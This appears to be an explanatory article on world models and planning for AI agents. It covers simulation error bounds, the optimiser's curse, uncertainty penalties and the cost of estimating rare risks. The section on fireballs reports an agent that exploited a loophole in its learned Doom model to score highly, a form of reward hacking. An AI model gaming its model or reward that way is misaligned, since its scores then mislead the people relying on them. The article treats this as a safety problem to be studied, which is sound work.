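*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an agent that found diamonds in 5.5% of episodes, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. It also learned without interacting with the game. The test ran for only 128 episodes, so this result too amounts to seven diamonds. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%, though even 3% would be well above Dreamer 4's result.

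The Mirror system generates a short video of how a skilled player would continue from the current scene. A second network then infers which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. Mirror generates new videos from the updated scene as the game continues, but it doesn't compare the consequences of different actions, so it is closer to imitation than to the planning loop above.

Ryu and colleagues take the result as evidence that their division of labour is better than Dreamer 4's combination of world model and policy. But other differences between the systems could also have contributed. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters, against 2 billion for Dreamer 4, and had already learned from a large amount of other video. Mirror also relied on a hand-written program that chose its subgoals based on the player's inventory and health.

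In another experiment, Ryu and colleagues gave Mirror video of players without the recorded button presses, so it had to learn the controls by playing. When the generated video showed a block breaking and the agent did not know how to break one, it kept pressing buttons, with some randomness added, until something worked. After about 140 hours of play, it made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of episodes but found no diamonds. An agent that can predict from video what should happen next may still need trials to learn which actions make it happen.

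*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that completed the game by defeating the Ender Dragon, using trial and error throughout. It took them 27 hours and 605 deaths, 69 of them caused by the dragon. They had been playing for about 21 hours before one of them worked out that crystals on nearby pillars were restoring the dragon's health. The agents acted by writing short programs and read the state of the game as text, which is much easier than working from the screen, so their result is not comparable with Dreamer 4's. It does show how well trial and error works when mistakes are easy to recover from. A dead player returns to the game within moments, and the agents even killed themselves on purpose to reset a dragon that had got stuck.

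That many failures would be impractical on a real robot, but training in imagination has begun to work for robots too. *Dream to Remember* (2026) started with a robot arm that succeeded at tabletop tasks in 50 to 55% of attempts after learning from 100 demonstrations of each. It trained a world model on six hours of data from people steering the arm around by remote control. Practice inside that model then raised success rates on three tasks by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points. During this practice, the real arm moved only for tests. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reviews similar work, including World-Gymnast, in which training inside a learned video model worked better than training in conventional simulation software.

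These tasks involve a table, a drawer and a cabinet, and six hours of play can cover much of what an arm might do there. An agent that will meet situations missing from its data may have to keep learning in the real world. *Physical AI* describes DayDreamer, a robot system that keeps collecting experience with its latest policy and uses that experience to update both its model and its policy. This lets it learn from mistakes it makes in use, but only after it has made them.

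### Agents that ignored a perfect simulator

Agents built on language models can plan without a separate world model, because the language model can predict what an action would do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict the outcome of each possible action on a web page and takes the most promising one. Its results get worse as it plans further ahead. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) tested an agent with a world model that improves with experience. Compared with an agent without a world model, it did better in two of the four test settings, equally well in one and worse in one.

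When such an agent fails, its predictions may have been wrong, or it may have used good predictions poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by giving agents a simulator that was never wrong, a copy of the environment in its current state where they could try actions. The four kinds of task were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, which involve pushing boxes onto marked squares.

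The agent had three modes of access to the simulator. In the first, it did not know the simulator existed. In the second, it could use the simulator whenever it liked, and in the third, it had to simulate every action before taking it. The table compares average results for the first two modes across the four tasks.

| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with the simulator available |
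|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse with a perfect simulator than without one, and the two that improved gained only one or two points. When the models had to use the simulator, average success fell further on every task. Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about pictures, with an ordinary video generator, Wan2.1, as the simulator. Five of the nine used it in fewer than 1% of cases, GPT-5 never used it, and access to it hardly changed the scores.

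The experiment's design may partly explain the strange result that perfect information made agents worse. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, a simulated step counts towards the same limit as a real one, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer steps left in which to act. However, the researchers attribute the result mostly to the agents. They used GPT-4o to help sort the failures by cause and found that many agents kept replanning without making progress. Agents also tended to simulate a single idea to confirm it rather than compare several. Agents succeeded less often in episodes with more simulation, though this may only be because they simulated more when a task was hard.

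All nine models are older than today's, so the results may be a poor guide to what current models would do. The newest, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was one of the two that gained anything. Its success rate in Sokoban rose from 6% to 14%. The results still show that an accurate simulator is not enough, since an agent also has to know when to use it and what to conclude from the result.

### Teaching an agent to imagine

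Agents can learn this skill. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) introduced a method called Agima and tested it on games including Sokoban. Sokoban suits the purpose because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push into a corner can lead to a trap, a state from which the puzzle can't be solved.

Agima starts with a model that can read and produce text and images. From worked examples, the model learns to propose a move, draw the resulting board, and use the drawing to choose the next move. In some examples it imagines a bad push and rejects it, and in others it compares two complete plans.

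Agima was trained on puzzles with two boxes and tested on puzzles with four. It saw the real board only once every five moves and solved 40% of the test puzzles. The same model trained to choose moves without drawing anything solved 2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no special training for the game, solved 20%. When Agima had to finish the puzzle without seeing the real board again, it solved 19%.

Replacing the agent's drawings with blank images cut its success in Sokoban from 40% to 1%. Perfectly accurate images raised it only from 40% to 43%, so the agent's own drawings were nearly good enough. In Pacman, where a ghost chases the player, accurate images raised success from 37% to 81%, so bad predictions were clearly the main problem there. In mazes, a different model that had learned to choose moves directly outperformed Agima, with 85% success against 59% when the real position was shown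 every three moves.

A second round of training dealt with the problem that Qian and colleagues had found. The agent received a reward only for solving the puzzle and had to learn how to use its imagination. Before this training, a version that had learned to compare plans imagined a second plan in about 80% of test puzzles, often when it expected the first to work. After 200 training steps, it did so in 22 to 37% of them, depending on the type of puzzle, and only after predicting that the first plan would fail. When the researchers carried out those rejected plans, at least 95% failed. This check does not measure how many bad plans the agent approves, which matters more for avoiding harm.

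Agima's foresight also came from real outcomes. The images in its worked examples came from the actual game, and a solver using the game's rules had certified which pushes were fatal. In the second round, the agent carried out at least 3,200 plans in the game, where ruining a puzzle does no harm. No comparable solver can certify which commands would ruin a company's database.

Similar training does help with ordinary computer work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how a computer system would respond to its commands. In one task, the agent had to make a mail server deliver messages correctly. Before the training, it misjudged the order in which the server applies its rules and ran out of time trying changes that didn't work. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject unknown recipients before checking the delivery settings, and it changed the right setting.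 Across a set of command-line tasks, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%, which left more than a fifth wrong.

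## How errors in the model grow and how planning seeks them out

The harm from a world model's errors depends on how fast they grow over a rollout and how strongly they influence which plan the agent picks.

### Two copies of one process

The standard result on how errors grow is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It gives the accuracy a model needs for every policy to earn almost the same total reward in the model as in the world. Halving the allowed error in that total requires estimating each transition probability four times as precisely, which by their count takes sixteen times as many visits to each state.

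Textbooks now state the lemma in a different form, which is easy to derive. Suppose that the real process and the model's version of it start in the same state and follow the same policy. Suppose also that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model predicts them exactly, and that at each step it puts at most 1% of the probability on the wrong next states. The two processes can then be run side by side so that, as long as they are in the same state, they move to the same next state at least 99% of the time. The chance that they have matched at every step up to step *t* is at least 0.99^*t*, or about 37% after 100 steps. They earn the same rewards while they match, but after that their rewards can differ by as much as 1 at every step.

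With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward *t* steps ahead counts for 0.99^*t* of its face value, and the largest possible total is 100. The expected difference between the two totals is therefore at most the sum, over all *t*, of

0.99^*t* × (1 − 0.99^*t*), which comes to 100 − 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 49.75.

The classical version of the lemma gives 99 for the same case. It replaces the chance of having parted, 1 − 0.99^*t*, with the simpler 0.01 × *t*. This is nearly exact for the first few steps, but by step 200 it puts the chance at 200%. Lobel and Parr (2024) identified this overcounting in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* and worked out the general formula without it. If γ is the discount factor, ε the share of probability misplaced at each step and ε_R the error in each reward, the difference is at most

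1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The table applies both versions to a model with a 1% error per step and correct rewards.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Classical bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.75 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Nobody can improve on the figures in the right-hand column without knowing more about the world, because Lobel and Parr give a case that reaches them. It compares two processes. One stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step. The other starts in the same state but has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a state that gives 0 and that it can never leave. In their example the model includes the second state by mistake, but the arithmetic is the same if the world contains a trap that the model has missed. The model then predicts a return of 100, when the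 actual return is about 50.

The guarantee is weaker still when the agent uses the model to choose a policy. The model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one the agent picks, so the loss can be as large as twice the bound, or 99.5 points out of 100 here. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1 point, the error per step would have to be about 1 in 20,000. All these figures also scale with the range of the rewards. If a single step can lose 10,000 points, as in the refrigerator example, the possible loss is about 10,000 times larger.

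### What counts as a small error

For years researchers limited the growth of errors by keeping rollouts short. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain that some studies used rollouts of fewer than ten steps because errors grow with each step. They also describe models that predict several steps at once. Such a model doesn't use its own predictions as inputs within that span, but each prediction may be less accurate because several steps are harder to predict than one.

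Jiang (2024) thinks people often blame compounding for problems that have another cause. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* points out that the error grows only in proportion to the horizon. Luo and colleagues say it grows with the square of the horizon, but both are describing the same lemma. The rates differ because Jiang measures the error as a share of the largest possible total, which itself grows with the horizon. By that measure, almost no method that learns from single steps does better, and many popular methods that use no model do worse.

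Jiang thinks the trouble usually lies in the single-step prediction. Many models predict one next state, such as an image, and are trained to minimise its distance from the real one. The lemma instead requires a high probability of predicting a state that can really occur. A slightly blurred image is close to the right one, but the real system never produces it, so by the lemma's standard the model is completely wrong. Jiang cites a 2017 study by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on pixels readily generated arrangements that the real system could never reach, and their predictions from there were often badly wrong.

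Distance is a good enough measure when nearby states have similar values. This holds in some classic control problems, and Jiang suggests it explains why models trained this way often work. It is less likely to hold where people can get hurt. A refrigerator landing on someone is far worse than one landing a metre away, even though the two states are close together.

Jiang also found a flaw in training a model only to predict rewards, which is roughly what MuZero does. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two levers pays 1, and the player sees the toss before choosing, so a player who uses this information always earns 1. The training data come from someone who pulled levers at random, and the model predicts the reward from only the starting state and the lever. The correct model simulates its own coin toss, independent of the real one, so its average squared error is 1/2. A wrong model in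 which both levers always pay 0.5 has an average squared error of 1/4. Training therefore selects the wrong model, which values perfect play at 0.5 instead of 1, and more data would not change this.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) follow the approach based on distance in *On Training in Imagination*, and separate two sources of error. One is ε_dyn, the largest distance between a predicted next state and the real one. The other is ε_rew, the largest error in a predicted reward. For worlds without randomness, they prove that the value of a policy in the model differs from its real value by at most

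ε_rew/(1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γ*R*/((1 − γ)(1 − γ*K*)).

Here *K* is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two nearby states, including the effect of the policy reacting differently to them. *R* is the most the reward can change per unit of distance, again including the policy's reaction. With γ = 0.99 and *R* = 1, the formula multiplies an error in the rewards by 100. It multiplies an error in the states by about 900 if each step shrinks gaps by a tenth (*K* = 0.9), and by 9,900 if gaps stay the same size. If each step can stretch gaps by 2%, γ*K* is greater than 1 and the formula gives no limit.

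Timor and colleagues checked the formula in 525 simulated cases, 375 of them from a standard control problem. It held in every case, but at the median it overstated the real difference about 65-fold (29-fold on the control problem and 286-fold on the others). In the worst cases the real difference came within 0.1% of the formula's limit, so the formula isn't simply loose. An agent that required this kind of guarantee before acting would reject many harmless plans, because it can't tell from the formula whether its case is typical or one of the worst. The formula is more practical for deciding how to divide a data budget between states and rewards, which Timor and colleagues also work out.

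### When tiny differences grow exponentially

In a chaotic system, small differences between states keep growing until they are as large as the system allows. If an error doubles every *d* days, starts at size *e* and becomes intolerable at size *E*, the forecast is useful for

*T* = *d* × log₂(*E*/*e*).

With a doubling time of one day and a starting error a thousandth of the tolerable size, *T* is about ten days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only another ten days. Under this formula, greater precision always extends *T*, but by very little.

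The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather is worse than this. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, Lorenz (1969) proposed that some systems that obey exact laws cannot be distinguished by observation from partly random ones. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* summarises his reason, which was that errors double faster at smaller scales and then spread to larger ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes seven days to spread from large storms to the pattern of the whole globe, half as long to reach large storms from the next scale down, and so on. The total time is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which never exceeds 14 days, however small the scale at which the error begins. Better instruments would therefore extend the forecast by less and less, and never past that limit.

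Two weeks is also the traditional estimate of how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. People usually credit Lorenz with it, but Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from a doubling time of five days. Later simulations changed the estimate only modestly. In one, reducing today's measurement errors tenfold extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

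Small errors grow fast in detailed physical simulations, as Lorenz described. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran a conventional weather model several times from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. A measure of the difference in the winds grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours, mostly in areas of rain and storms. After two days, the growth slowed to a doubling roughly every day.

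Selz and Craig then ran the same test on six AI weather models, and none of them reproduced this behaviour in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast growth, as if the atmosphere were more predictable than it is. In others the differences grew quickly, but because of numerical noise, and in two models the fast growth disappeared when the same program ran on a different kind of processor. The experiment used a single starting date. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models that forecast probabilities, and they also had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth of very small errors.

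These models nevertheless forecast better than the best physical ones on many common measures. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based partly on a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. The researchers trained 12 networks of identical design on records of this atmosphere that varied in completeness. Networks trained on the full record reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The official versions of the Pangu-Weather model show the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one that moves an hour at a time has error growth much more like the real atmosphere's but gives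 useful forecasts for only 2.0 days.

A model can evidently learn the average effect of small-scale events without simulating them, and so avoid the errors that simulating them would introduce. This mostly helps an agent, which needs accurate predictions but not a simulation of every cloud. But such a model also understates its own uncertainty. If the agent estimates uncertainty by starting rollouts from slightly different states, the rollouts will diverge too slowly, and the agent will overestimate how far ahead it can predict. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the missing physics helps to explain why AI models struggle with unprecedented extremes, where forecasts matter most for safety.

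Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state until the AI model GraphCast reproduced the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjusted states cut the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill until day 33. They conclude that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for at least a month, if someone could find the right starting state in advance.

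That conclusion is hard to assess because the method uses the outcome it then predicts. The adjusted states also fit GraphCast much better than they fit other models. They reduced the error at four days by 62% in GraphCast but by 21% in Pangu-Weather. Some of that difference arose because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, but Vonich and Hakim accept that their procedure partly corrected for GraphCast's own errors. An agent that searches for good plans in its model could likewise find plans that suit the model's errors.

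### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value causes disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose an agent compares 100 plans, all truly worth 0, and its estimate for each includes independent, normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all 100 estimates fall below a value *x* is the chance that one does, raised to the power of 100, and it reaches 50% when *x* is about 2.46. The highest estimate averages about 2.5, so on average the agent expects about 2.5 from a plan worth 0.

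| Plans compared, all truly worth 0 | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The disappointment is smaller when the plans differ in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected some of their original figures. If one plan is much better than the rest, it is usually chosen because of its true value rather than an error in its estimate.

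Smith and Winkler's remedy, which their abstract describes as "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust each score using Bayesian statistics before comparing plans. If the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in a score has standard deviation *s*, the best estimate of a plan's value is its score divided by 1 + *s*². A plan that scores 3 with a noise of 2 then has an estimated value of 0.6, while a plan that scores 2 with a noise of 0.5 has an estimated value of 1.6, so the adjustment reverses their order. It works only if the agent knows roughly how noisy each score is, which is difficult when the noise comes from faults in its own model.

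The curse is more dangerous when the model can fail to predict an injury. Suppose an agent considers 100 quick plans that would each hurt someone, and its model fails to predict the injury in 1% of such plans, independently of one another. The chance that at least one harmful plan looks safe is 63%. With 1,000 plans, it is more than 99.99%. If the quick plans score higher than the safe ones, the agent will then choose a harmful plan that looks safe. A more thorough search therefore makes harm more likely unless the model also improves.

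Running more rollouts doesn't correct errors in the model. It would help the agent in the refrigerator example whose hundred rollouts happened to contain no injury, because that agent's model was correct and its sample was too small. But if the model leaves out the injury, a million rollouts will too. Timor and colleagues prove a similar result for training in imagination, where random noise in the learned rewards averages out over many rollouts but systematic bias does not.

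### An agent that stopped the fireballs

Training can be a much stronger search than picking from a list, because each round of practice moves the policy further in whatever direction the model rewards. The best-known early example is in *World Models* (2018) by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Their agent had to dodge fireballs in a scene from the video game *Doom*, and it scored a point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100. It practised entirely inside a learned model of the game, where it found a loophole that the real game doesn't have. It could move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could move to make the fireball vanish.

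With the model at its most predictable setting, the agent survived for an average of about 2,090 steps in the dream but only 190 in the real game, where an agent that moved at random lasted slightly longer. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that the trick no longer worked reliably. At the best setting, the average fell to about 920 steps in the dream and rose to about 1,090 in the game. Further randomness lowered both scores. Finding the best setting required testing in the real game, which took only time.

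That model was tiny by present standards, but a better model doesn't remove the problem. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, explain it as a mismatch between two goals. Training makes a model accurate on average over the situations in its data, but the result of planning depends on its accuracy in the situations the chosen plan leads to. A model that is right 99% of the time can still be wrong about one crucial transition, and a policy can learn to pass through that transition repeatedly.

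One defence is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data. Luo and colleagues present a second version of the simulation lemma that shows why this works. It bounds the error in a policy's value by the sum of two terms, one for the model's average error on its training data and one for how far the policy departs from the behaviour that produced those data. Dreamer 4 keeps the second term small by penalising departures from the imitation policy. However, this also prevents the agent from departing far from what the people in its recordings did, even where something else would be better or safer.

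### Penalising uncertain predictions

MOPO, a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the agent depart from its data but charges it for doing so. It trains several neural networks on the same fixed records. Each predicts the next state together with a margin of error, and MOPO takes the widest margin as its measure of uncertainty, *u*. The policy then practises in the model with a reduced reward at every step:

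penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × *u*.

The designer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the agent is. With λ = 2, a step with a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4 counts as 2, while a step with a predicted reward of 5.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5 counts as 4.5, so the agent prefers the second.

The simulation lemma justifies this. The gap between a policy's value in the model and its real value is the sum of what the model's errors contribute at each step. If the penalty at each step is at least as large as that step's contribution, the penalised total can't be higher than the real value. The agent may still miss a better plan, but the plan it picks will do at least as well, on average, as its penalised score. This deals with both the growth of errors and the planner's tendency to seek them out, because the agent no longer picks a plan just because the model overrates it.

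Other methods changed how the penalty works. MOReL, also from 2020, ends the rollout with a large penalty if the networks disagree too much. COMBO (2021) drops the uncertainty estimate and lowers the value of any imagined situation that looks unlike the data. MOBILE (2023) measures how much the networks disagree about the value of the next state, so disagreements that don't affect that value don't count. COMBO and MOBILE did better than MOPO on standard tests.

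Dann and colleagues try to correct the model instead of restraining the agent. One program looks for the policy whose value in the model differs most from its value in the world, and another adjusts the model to reduce that difference. They prove that finding this policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward at each step is the size of the model's error, so they avoid searching through all policies directly, which would be impossible. In simulated control tasks, this method reduced the model's errors in the situations that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained entirely in the improved model did almost as well as the best possible.

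This addresses the source of the problem, but it requires new data from the situations where the model is most wrong. Collecting such data is easy and safe in a simulated task, but in a hospital it would mean trying the plans whose outcomes the model is least able to predict, and some of those plans will be harmful. A penalty is better suited to an agent that can learn only from existing records.

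### Errors that the model is sure about

MOPO's guarantee holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the possible harm, and the networks that make the predictions also supply the estimate of that harm. If all the networks are confident and wrong, the penalty is close to 0 where it should be large.

The refrigerator example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the agent has a log of 50 refrigerators pushed from windows, and each push had a 1% chance of injuring someone. The log then has a 61% chance of containing no injuries. If it contains none, and the agent trains five simple models on random selections from it, every model will estimate the chance of injury as 0 and predict no variation in outcomes. The measured uncertainty is therefore 0, so no penalty applies, and the window scores 10 against 5.5 for the stairs.

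Using networks of different designs helps less than one might hope. Selz and Craig tested six weather models that differed greatly in size and design, including a hybrid containing conventional physics, but none got the growth of small errors right. They found that design made little difference and suspected the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the fault to small, fast events missing from those data. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety research, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that the model that predicts and the model that evaluates can fail at once when they rely on the same data or internal representation.

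An agent can be more cautious if it considers how much evidence it has, not only whether its models agree. The agent has logged 50 pushes without an injury, but an injury rate as high as 5.8% would still have a 5% chance of producing that log. An agent that assumes this rate scores the window at about −570 and takes the stairs. Kearns and Singh's 2002 method is similarly cautious. It counts a state as known only after the agent has tried every action there many times, and it merges all unknown states into one that gives zero reward and that the agent can't leave. Because their rewards are never negative, a plan can't collect more reward in this reduced model than in the real world. For an agent that could injure people, the unknown states would need the worst possible reward instead of 0.

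Counting has drawbacks. It works when the same states recur, but a robot's camera hardly ever records the same image twice. The agent therefore has to decide which situations are similar enough to count together. Counting can also require a lot of data. The window is better than the stairs only if the chance of injury is below 0.045%, and to rule out a higher rate with the same confidence, the agent would need a log of about 6,700 pushes without an injury. If the log doesn't include whether anyone was on the pavement, the agent has no injuries to count and no reason to suspect that any are missing, so it would have to check the model's predictions against what happens in the street.

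## Why possible futures cannot all be computed

Even if an agent's world model had no errors, so that every rollout was a fair sample of what could really happen, the agent could not simulate every possible future. There are far more of them than any computer can run.

If the agent can choose among ten actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible action sequences. Simulating each one once, at a billion sequences a second, would take about 3,200 years. A computer a thousand times faster would need only about three years, but planning three steps further ahead would bring the time back to about 3,200 years. If chance also affects the outcome, each sequence has to be simulated more than once because it can turn out in many ways.

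Simulation takes less computation when many sequences of actions lead to the same states. A robot that can move in four directions on a floor of 100 squares has about a trillion possible 20-step walks, but it can only be on one of 100 squares at any step. It can therefore work backwards from the last step, comparing the four moves from each square at each step, which takes 100 × 4 × 20 = 8,000 calculations. Real situations rarely have so few states. A building with 300 light switches has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

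### Sampling the tree of futures

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that an agent can plan well without going through all the states. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state:

1. From the current state, run the simulator *C* times for each action.
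2. Do the same from every state this produces, and so on down to the horizon.
3. Give the states at the bottom a value of 0.
4. Work back up. Score each action by its reward plus the average discounted value of its *C* next states, and give each state the score of its best action.
5. Take the action with the highest score at the top.

With *k* actions and a horizon of *H* steps, this takes about (*kC*)^*H* simulator runs. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula because the agent needs only an average, which a modest sample can estimate well even if it misses nearly all the possible outcomes. For the same reason, a pollster needs no larger sample in a large country than in a small one.

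The number of runs, however, still grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten actions and five samples of each, looking four steps ahead takes about 6 million runs, and looking twenty steps ahead takes about 10^34. Guaranteeing accuracy takes many more. Suppose there are two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the largest possible total is 10. To guarantee a policy within 1 point of the best, the formulas from Kearns and colleagues give a horizon of 79 steps and a *C* of about 55 billion, or roughly 10^870 runs for one decision. Sampling less at deeper levels reduces this to about its square root. Practical planners give up the guarantee and use far smaller trees, often with an estimated value at the bottom.

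No algorithm that can only run the simulator can avoid exponential growth in every case. Kearns and colleagues prove this with a world that works like a combination lock. The agent makes a series of left-or-right choices, and only one combination, set at random, earns a reward. With 40 choices there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, and an agent that has tried half of them has a 50% chance of having found the right one. For an agent that must avoid harm, the equivalent is a world where one path is safe and almost all the others hurt someone. If only one path in a trillion were harmful, nearly any choice would be safe.

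Most problems have more structure than a lock. In *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026), the agent draws one shared set of next states at each step and uses it to score every action, giving more weight to the states that the action makes more likely. Because the actions share these states, the tree stops branching. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that under certain conditions the number of samples grows no faster than a fixed power of the horizon. One condition is that different actions lead to largely the same states, with different probabilities. A robot with slightly noisy motors may satisfy this. The lock doesn't, because each choice leads to a state that no other choice can reach. In simulated control tasks, the method did much better than tree-based planners at long horizons.

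An agent can also avoid the tree by comparing complete policies. Suppose it has a list of 1,000 policies, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. By a standard statistical bound, about 53,000 rollouts per policy are enough to estimate all the values to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. At twenty steps per rollout, this takes about a billion simulated steps, and doubling the horizon only doubles that number. But the agent learns only which policy on its list is best, and they may all be bad. Imagination training has a similar advantage in computation, since it gradually improves one policy instead of searching a tree.

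### When part of the world is hidden

Planning gets harder when the agent can't see the whole state. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that if the agent always sees the full state, the time needed to compute the best policy grows polynomially with the number of states. If part of the state is hidden, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Sokoban on boards of any size is also PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case, though nobody has proved it.

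The difficulty comes from the agent's need to use all its past observations as evidence about the part of the state it can't see. If it saw the full state, it could ignore how it got there. Suppose it makes ten decisions, each between two actions, and receives one of two observations after each decision. It might then have to choose in any of 1,023 different situations, which gives 2^1,023, or about 10^308, possible policies.

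Restricting the agent to simple policies helps somewhat. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best policy with a short description belongs to an easier complexity class, though still a hard one. Even calculating one such policy's expected reward exactly is hard, but estimating it from rollouts is easy. *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* (2000) proves that a finite amount of simulation can be enough to pick a nearly best policy from a limited class, even in an infinitely large world with hidden states. An agent in a real office or street never sees everything, so it will have to settle for something like this.

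### Rare disasters

An agent that has estimated an average to within 0.01 still knows little about a disaster with a probability of one in a million. To be 95% confident that a plan's risk of disaster is below that level, the agent needs about 3 million rollouts without a disaster. If one disaster occurs, it needs about 4.7 million rollouts in total for the same confidence. Measuring a risk of that size to within about 10% takes around 100 million rollouts.

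At one second per rollout, 3 million rollouts take 35 days on one processor or 50 minutes on a thousand. That is practical for a single important decision, but not for every action of an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. The agent can't accept the risk either, because a one-in-a-million chance of disaster per action would lead to about one disaster every three years, or about 1,000 a day across a million copies of the agent.

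Sparse sampling also takes more computation when the stakes are high, because *C* grows with the square of the largest possible reward or penalty. In the refrigerator example, the injury raises that maximum from 10 to 10,000, so each action needs at least a million times as many samples for the same accuracy.

An agent can reduce the computation needed by making disasters more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a disaster happens only if six independent safeguards all fail, each with a probability of 10%, so the real risk is one in a million. The agent simulates a world in which each safeguard fails half the time, so 1 rollout in 64 ends in disaster. It then weights each disaster by its real probability divided by its probability in the altered world, which is (0.1/0.5)^6 = 0.000064. Multiplying this weight by 1/64 gives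 the real risk of one in a million. With 10,000 rollouts, the estimate has a typical error of about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 160 million rollouts for the same accuracy.

According to Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, the corrected estimate is right on average if the altered simulation gives some probability to everything that can really happen. In practice, the agent also has to know which events to make common. Suppose a software fault that bypasses all six safeguards also occurs in two runs out of a million. The simulator includes the fault, but nobody knows that it matters, so it stays at its natural rate. There is a 98% chance that 10,000 rollouts won't include it. If they don't, the agent will estimate the risk at about one in a million, with a small apparent error, when the true figure is three in a million.

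Another method, called splitting, restarts the simulation from near misses. The agent finds rollouts in which one safeguard has failed, starts many new rollouts from there, keeps those in which a second safeguard fails, and so on. Six rounds of 1,000 short rollouts would estimate the same risk to within about 23%. But splitting needs a measure of how close a situation is to disaster, and a fault that bypasses the safeguards can cause a disaster without a near miss first.

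A budget of a trillion simulated steps, which takes about 17 minutes at a billion steps a second, shows how differently these costs grow.

| What the agent computes | What a trillion simulated steps allow |
|---|---|
| Every sequence of ten possible actions, in a world without chance | 11 steps ahead |
| A sampled tree with ten actions and five samples of each | 7 steps ahead |
| The best policy on a fixed list, over 20 steps, with each value to within 0.01 | A list of more than 500,000 policies |
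| An upper limit on the risk of one 20-step plan, with 95% confidence | About 6 in 100 billion |
| The same for each of 1,000 plans | About 6 in 100 million |

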